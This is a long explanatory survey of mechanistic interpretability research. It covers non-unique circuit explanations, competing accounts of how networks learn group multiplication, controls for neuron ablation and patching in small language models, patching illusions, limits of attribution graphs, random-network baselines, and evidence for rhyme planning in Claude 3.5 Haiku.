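The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow section with three neurons per layer. They searched only the narrow section, using the activity that real images produced there, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The result shows that the problem can occur with inputs richer than the four rows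 of a truth table. It is weaker evidence that the problem occurs in larger networks, since the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

Stricter criteria could reduce the count, as when one additional kind of test cut the number of algorithms from 56 to four. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, or to show that whatever it leaves out has no causal effect. They also suggest testing each explanation against several different criteria. They didn't run these tests, so nobody knows how many of the 45,543 labelled circuits would pass.

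### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Another response is that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass, as long as they let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic response seriously and trace it to philosophers such as van Fraassen. They cite a dispute over whether a successful patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Defenders of the patching method replied, among other things, that its explanation still let them predict and manipulate the model.

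In the XOR network, the reply works for any purpose that the tests cover. All 85 circuits give the right output for every input, and all 159 assignments correctly predict the result of every swap. Someone who needs only those predictions could use any of them. But suppose an engineer wants to remove the step that records "at least one input is 1" from the second network. The surviving explanations place this step in two different neurons, and the engineer can't tell from the perfect scores whether to change one, the other, or both, because the scores come from swaps and removing a neuron is a different intervention.

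If rival accounts agree about every possible observation, choosing between them makes no difference to prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. In the conference summary of their paper, they add that non-uniqueness becomes a problem if interpretability is meant to provide understanding.

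### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

A computer search produced the XOR explanations, and nobody had argued for any particular one. In 2023, by contrast, two teams studying the same kind of network each proposed a different algorithm for it.

The networks learn to combine members of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set, such that every combination can be undone. Both teams worked mainly on S5, the group of all 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where doing one shuffle and then another has the same effect as some single shuffle. A network takes two shuffles as input, passes them through one hidden layer, and scores each possible answer. The hidden neurons apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

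In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that these networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining members. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are numbered 1, 2 and 3, each shuffle in S3 matches a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

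If the first shuffle swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and the next swaps the cards in places 2 and 3, together they move card 1 to place 3, card 2 to place 1 and card 3 to place 2. As matrices, the two shuffles are reflections, and their product is a rotation. According to the matrix account, the network looks up both matrices and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries of the result, a sum called the trace. The right candidate's inverse cancels the product, which gives a trace of 2, while every other candidate gives a lower trace.

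Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different method in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two shuffles that leave card 1 in place. Combining each member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle gives a coset, such as the two shuffles that move card 1 to place 3. In their account, neurons compute which cosets the combined shuffle does not belong to.

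A neuron tests whether card 1 ends up in place 3 by adding two numbers. The first shuffle contributes 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether it moves card 1 to place 1, 2 or 3. The next shuffle contributes −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the card it moves to place 3 comes from place 1, 2 or 3. The sum is 0 exactly when these two middle places are the same, so that card 1 ends up in place 3. Any other sum activates either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed, and the network lowers the scores of all answers that put card 1 in place 3. In the example, both middle places are place 2, so this test leaves those scores unchanged. The network runs nine such tests, one for each combination of card and final place, and only the right answer's score is never lowered.

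The table gives the results of both methods for the example, with each failed test counting equally.

| Candidate: final places of cards 1, 2 and 3 | Trace in the matrix account | Failed tests in the coset account |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (correct) | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −1 | 3 |

The trace is always 2 minus the number of failed tests. The two methods therefore separate the answers by the same margins, so the network's scores are not enough to tell which method it uses. Evidence that distinguishes them has to come from inside the network.

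### What each team found

The matrix account predicted that a network's scores would follow the traces, that its input weights would hold the entries of the matrices, and that its hidden layer would contain the entries of the product matrix. Chughtai and colleagues found all three in a network trained on S5. The traces of two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores, and the same two representations accounted for almost all of its input weights. The researchers also recovered the product matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the product of the larger representation from the hidden layer raised the network's error above that of random guessing, while removing the parts that depended on only one of the two shuffles had no effect.

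The coset account predicts that a neuron's input from each shuffle will take only a few values, one for each coset. The matrix account does not imply this. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six cards. In the vast majority of neurons, the input was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. When they removed the other neurons from the S5 networks, 126 of the 128 lost no accuracy.

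They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account. For example, the scores would follow the traces under either account, because the number of cosets that two shuffles share rises and falls with the trace. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a shuffle consists of an even or odd number of swaps.

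They tested their account further by altering the networks in ways chosen to break or preserve the coset mechanism, and the results matched their predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the experiment on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. The coset algorithm can't work there because 53 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0.

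| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

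Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result especially informative because the network's error fell, which the matrix account did not predict. But the error also fell in the networks that add modulo 53. These results were about as likely without the coset algorithm as with it, so they give the coset account little support, although different results could have refuted it.

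### A single account of both findings

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. The coset account did not specify which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets, and many assignments that fit it would make the network perform badly.

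The triangle shows how both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. Every shuffle in S3 moves the triangle's corners onto one another. We can choose a line through the triangle's centre, and a scale, so that corners 1, 2 and 3 lie at positions 2, 0 and −2 along the line, the numbers in the coset example. The neuron's input from one shuffle therefore depends only on where a single corner goes, as in the coset account, and is also a combination of the entries of that shuffle's matrix, as in the matrix account.

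Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors a ρ-set if a representation moves them onto one another in this way. They proved that any weight pattern with both of the earlier properties must come from a ρ-set. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors, and all its neurons measure along the same line. Adding up their contributions gives scores that depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer.

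This account also explained why networks learned one of S5's two four-dimensional irreducible representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across all the representations of S5, the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learned it.

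### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues then tested how much of a network's performance each explanation could guarantee, using a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. The steps are:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. Calculate a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.
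3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can shift this comparison.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible shift. The real network must get these right.

Suppose the margin is at least 5 and the difference between the two networks can reduce it by at most 3. Then the right answer still wins by at least 2 in the real network, and we know this without running it on that input. If the difference could reduce the margin by 6, the calculation would not guarantee a correct answer, even if the network always gave one.

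Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations in S5 also gives its accuracy, without any explanation, so a guarantee of accuracy is evidence of understanding only if it takes less computation than checking every pair. In the idealised ρ-set network, the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough to calculate it. The whole procedure for obtaining the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

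The researchers trained 100 networks on S5, with an average accuracy of 100%. The coset explanation guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an average minimum of 50.4%, with values close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 did not match the ρ-set explanation, either because their neurons did not all measure along the same line or because some pairs of vectors were missing. The guaranteed minimum for the other 55 averaged 91.7%.

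The 0% result shows that the coset account leaves out too much to guarantee the network's accuracy, at least by this method. It does not refute the account, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the account left unspecified in order to turn it into a proof. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A good guarantee is stronger evidence, because a quick proof is hard to obtain from a structure that the network lacks. But another explanation might yield an equally good guarantee, so the method does not show that an explanation is unique.

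The dispute over S5 was thus a case of transient underdetermination. Trace scores and interventions on whole networks were consistent with more than one account, but a closer study of the same kind of weights showed how the main findings fit together. The combined account was still incomplete for nearly half of the networks.

### Work since 2025

Later research has extended this outcome. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, for any finite group, and that each neuron's weights become aligned in much the way that Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem concerns an approximation of early training in networks that use a quadratic activation instead of ReLU and are trained on every pair of inputs. It supports the part of the combined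 account that comes from representations, but it does not establish that the vectors form a finite ρ-set, the property that makes a neuron constant on cosets.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset idea to approximate cosets, which can exist even when a group has no suitable subgroups. It uses them to describe two apparently different circuits for modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza", as versions of one general algorithm. The networks that add modulo 53 can't use exact cosets, but they may use a related method, which could be one reason they responded to the interventions in the same way. Their response still shows that the interventions do not identify the exact coset algorithm.

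For tasks that aren't groups, the matrix account may apply only within parts of the input space. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies a transformer trained to multiply numbers modulo n, where some numbers, such as 0, have no inverse. According to the paper, the computation appears to split into separate regions of the input space, and local representations explain a substantial fraction of the model's scores in each.

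Researchers still can't say in advance which representations a network will use. Chughtai and colleagues found that the choice varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes it as something researchers discover after training. He and colleagues found that their networks favoured representations with more dimensions, which tend to start with larger weights. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), networks trained on the symmetries of a triangle learned the one-dimensional representation first, then the two-dimensional one after a delay that grew with the number of elements they had to combine. An explanation of one network may therefore be right about another network's general method but wrong about which representations it uses.

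## Interventions in pretrained language models and the controls they need

A pretrained language model is too large for anyone to list all its possible explanations, as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR networks. Researchers usually change a few components and check whether the answer changes. In an example published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 of its neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

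The comparison with random neurons shows that not just any 18 neurons would have worked. It leaves open whether all 18 were necessary, whether other neurons could have had the same effect, and whether the 18 hold any information about this riddle. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes Goodfire's demonstration and examines these questions in smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

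### Twelve neurons with a constant signal

In Study 1, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit margin between the right letter and the wrong one, and selected 12 neurons largely by how much zeroing them reduced that margin. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. In other checks, the effects of single neurons were almost perfectly additive, and the subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings. Zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

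Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. The neurons were almost equally active on every question. Their activity had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions, so zeroing a neuron changes its activity far more than swapping in another question's value does. The model depends on this activity, but the activity varies too little between questions to determine whether the model answers "Paris" or "Stockholm".

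The zeroing result was about as likely if the neurons supplied a constant as if they held information about the question, so it gave little reason to prefer either account. The swap distinguished between the two. It does not show that Qwen3-0.6B has no neurons specific to Paris, because Yavuz estimated a neuron's effect partly from the size of its activity, which favours neurons that are always strongly active.

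### Why the ablation method matters

Zeroing, averaging and swapping a component's output make different comparisons. Zeroing compares the normal run with a state that may never occur in ordinary use. Replacing the output with its average removes whatever distinguishes this input from typical ones. Swapping in the output from a second input removes only what differs between the two, so a neuron that represents France would seem to have no effect if both inputs were questions about French cities.

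A circuit found with one method may therefore look incomplete or oversized with another. Circuit faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues found faithfulness scores to be highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in the ablation method.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that later layers may compensate when an earlier one is ablated, and they called this the Hydra effect.

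### Changing "Scar" to "Simba"

Study 2 used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer, or bridge, is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge as the answer.

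For each chain of questions that a model could solve with a clear margin, Yavuz ran the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activity of 12 selected neurons into the run on the combined question. In most chains, the model then ranked the bridge (the answer to the first step) above the right answer.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
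| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model prefers the bridge after patching | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's written answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Model prefers the bridge after patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that suffices | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chains with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In the *Lion King* chain, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group worked, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that each reversed the model's preference. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not check the text the model would generate.

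Disjoint subsets that each change the answer can result from simple addition, so they are not by themselves evidence of rival mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons removes the same share of the margin. If the full group's effect is 2.4 times the margin, each neuron removes a fifth of it. Any six then remove 1.2 times the margin, so either half of the group can change the answer on its own. If the full effect is only 1.5 times the margin, each neuron removes an eighth, and it takes nine to change the answer, so any two successful subsets overlap.

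The real effects were roughly additive. Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, occurring in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4 logits but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. Two different sets of six neurons can both be sufficient, and claims about them conflict only if each set is supposed to be the only mechanism.

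These groups of neurons were more specific than the one in Study 1. On their own chain, they had a median effect of 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin, compared with 0.09 to 0.18 when Yavuz used the same neurons to patch other chains. But giving them values from an unrelated combined question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer and does not require information about Simba.

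The experiment also does not show that the model normally goes through Simba to reach Scar. At the last token of the first-step question, the model is about to answer "Simba", so the patch may simply insert that answer. Two of the chains could be used for a better test, which Yavuz did not run. One asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and the other for the capital of the country with the Pyramids of Giza. A patch that replaced France with Egypt in the first question should make the model answer "Cairo" if the model uses the country to find the capital, or "Egypt" if the patch only inserts an answer.

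The models and samples are small, with one random group per question, and the results provide no direct evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Researchers can patch a single direction in a component's activity, rather than whole neurons, and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the model's output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

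Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x, and only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

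With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units instead adds 2 to each, because the source is 4 higher on the first unit and equal on the second, an average difference of 2. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as when the stored input is replaced, but the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because the patch transferred part of the difference in the disconnected first unit to the dormant second unit, which activated it.

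Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Ann and Bea found a mango. Bea gave it to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model picks that name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing, but Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the repeated name's position in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

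| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

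The lead is the difference between the two names' logits, and a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect the stream. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction took away most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect in the corresponding tests, where the disconnected part was whatever the three main name-copying heads do not read. The researchers even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

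They saw the same pattern when they patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches closely resemble a common method for editing facts in a model's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

### The reply, and what the dispute was about

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, replied within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They repeated the main experiment and got similar results, changing about 4% of answers through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream. But they objected to calling the effect an illusion and to several parts of the evidence.

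One objection concerns removing the disconnected part of a direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit is clearly the right one to patch, but its direction also has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. However, the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore fails to distinguish the right direction from the misleading one here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the axes swaps the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have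 to mix the activity of different components.

Wu and colleagues also regarded the 4% as a null result. The right name's lead can halve without changing the answer, for instance if the name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share one signal, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer. In their data, the right name led by 3.5 logits on average, or odds of about 33 to 1. Halving that lead reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though the answer usually stays the same.

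The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and each direction may do no more than return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The name experiment met this standard, since its test set used new names, objects and sentence templates.

Some of these disagreements are factual, and more experiments could show whether the fact directions work on new facts, or whether several MLPs together change the answer. Neither team disputes the arithmetic of the patch, but they differ about the aim of explanation. Makelov and colleagues want to know what carries the information in ordinary runs, so they consider a pathway that only the patch activates misleading. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such a pathway as a discovery about the network's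 latent causal structure. Either kind of direction may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. But "the layer-8 MLP stores the name's position" is a claim about ordinary runs, and a dormant pathway could also explain the evidence for it.

### The limits of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic's researchers describe these in detail in the paper that introduced the method and in its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

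The error terms appear in a graph as nodes with no incoming arrows, so the graph cannot show what produces them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one, but not that the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how Claude selected 1945.

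A further problem is mechanistic unfaithfulness, where the replacement model produces the right activity through a different mechanism. To measure it, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. One cause may be that a cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once. With separate transcoders for each layer, the researchers saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction.

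Experiments on the original model are supposed to catch such errors, but the method guarantees some of their success. The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another is the same calculation that produced the arrow between them in the graph. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, whether or not the rest of the graph is right, so the drop in B is almost no evidence for the rest of the graph (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The effects on C and on the word, however, can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's output the most important evidence.

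Even this evidence depends partly on the researchers' choices. To change the output, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values instead of setting them to zero, and they typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. A more systematic test on 20 prompts compared each feature's influence on other features in the graph with the measured effect of ablating it. The correlation was 0.72, although some of that agreement is again by construction. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features matter, but researchers still need to test a particular path separately.

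Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published examples, including the Dallas question, as success cases and proofs that certain mechanisms exist. Such a case can support a claim about how Claude handled one prompt, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude works that way, especially since prompts that depend crucially on attention are less likely to yield a readable graph.

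### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings about untrained neural networks with random weights.

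Several methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, can still look sensible after a network's weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as transcoders do, and found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Researchers have reported the same problem with probes, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

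The new experiments in *Dead Salmons* cover only correlations and probes. One set of probes used the activity of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether film reviews were favourable. They did better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies.

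BERT's other layers may still contain the information. Words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review, and random layers can pass that information on. A probe may succeed because of something the model has computed or something that was present in the input, and comparing the trained and random networks helps separate the two.

The paper recommends a simple test. Researchers run the same method on many randomised networks and calculate

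p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. Resetting one block tests what that block contributes, while randomising everything except the trained embeddings shows how much of a result comes from the word vectors alone.

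Even if an explanation beats random networks, other explanations may also fit the results. Suppose a model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If we zero either node, the other still produces the right output, so circuits with only A, only B or both all pass an ablation test. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same change to B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both.

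*Dead Salmons* asks researchers to state the interventions whose effects an explanation should predict, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should also report the uncertainty of their results and, if several explanations survive testing, all of them. Finding the interventions that separate redundant pathways in a large network remains an open problem.

### Which control excludes which rival

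The right control depends on the rival explanation. The table pairs each control with the explanation a favourable result can rule out.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Change random neurons in the same layers | Any disturbance of this size would change the answer |
| Give the selected neurons their values from other inputs | The neurons supply a constant signal with no information about this input |
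| Test every subset of the group | Only the full group can produce the effect |
| Test new wordings and new examples | The effect depends on the examples used in the search |
| Remove the disconnected part of a direction, and patch the whole component | The patch works by opening a dormant pathway |
| Insert a different intermediate answer and look for the final answer that follows from it | The patch merely inserts an answer for the model to repeat |
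| Measure indirect effects and the output, with attention free to change | The agreement with an attribution graph is built into the experiment |
| Apply the same method to randomised networks | The method would give this result without any training |
| Set one pathway to a value that conflicts with the input | A circuit that omits this pathway is complete |

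## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the original evidence and its rival readings

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues argued that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it wrote "His". Several later papers on planning in language models start from this experiment. Its interventions are more thorough than most, but their results fit more than one account of how the model works.

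### Improvisation, forward planning and backward planning

A model can rhyme without planning. In what Lindsey and colleagues call pure improvisation, it writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then chooses a last word that both makes sense and rhymes. If it plans, it chooses a possible last word at the start of the line and writes towards it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word or concept early on, and that representation causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the model uses the same representation to choose the words in between so that they lead up to the target. Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already has an Austin feature active at "Texas", and removing it stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later.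 This is forward planning, but it is also backward planning only if the feature helps to produce "is", which is unlikely, since "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital. A successful probe doesn't establish a plan either, since a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that just prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that backward planning succeeds only if the words in between make the target more likely. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give a procedure for distinguishing planning from improvisation. They find a feature that promotes a later word, subtract it at an early position, and let the model continue. They count it as a planning feature if the next token changes, at least one word in between changes, and the later word disappears. If the feature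 matters only immediately before the word appears, they call it improvisation. They don't classify cases where the word is already in the prompt or the steered text is nonsense.

### What the researchers changed at the newline

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised its rhymes, but their attribution graph for the word "rabbit" showed an important part of the circuit on the newline token between the two lines. Features active at "it" promoted features for the rhyming sound, which in turn promoted features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features then promoted features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit".

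They then changed these features at the newline in the original model, using 5 to 15 times the features' normal maximum activity. In one set of experiments, they fixed the line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and recorded what the model wrote next. In another, they let the model write the whole line and took 500 samples for each change.

| Change at the newline | Completion of "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
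|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, others about 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "-it" sound and inject an "-ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

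With the line fixed, the two candidates behave like alternatives, and "habit" replaces "rabbit" when "rabbit" is suppressed. But when the model is free to write the whole line, suppressing "rabbit" makes "habit" slightly less common, and the model more often repeats "it" from the first line.

The researchers also tested the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature they had found in another poem. It affected the probability of "green" only when applied at the newline, several tokens before the word it changed. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were also active only there.

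To find out whether the candidates affect the rest of the line, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". This result is the researchers' most direct evidence of backward planning. It also matches the kind of influence that Nainani and colleagues require, because the suppression changed the next word and a word in between as well as removing "rabbit".

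Finally, they injected "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The "rabbit" feature seems to represent the animal as much as the word, because one of its published successes ends in "hare".

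### The authors' caveats

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. They call the planning they found basic and, as with their other examples, make no claim about how common it is.

Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. The position sweep covers only one poem, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the original paper gives no steering strength for it. A position that has no effect at one strength might have one at another.

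### A stored rhyme cue

Alternatively, the newline may hold only the sound of the rhyme, which the model uses when the line is almost finished. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a circuit of this kind in the open model Qwen-3. Partway through the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring the rhyming sound forward, which makes a suitable word more likely. Under the definitions above, the cue counts as forward planning for a sound, with no backward planning.

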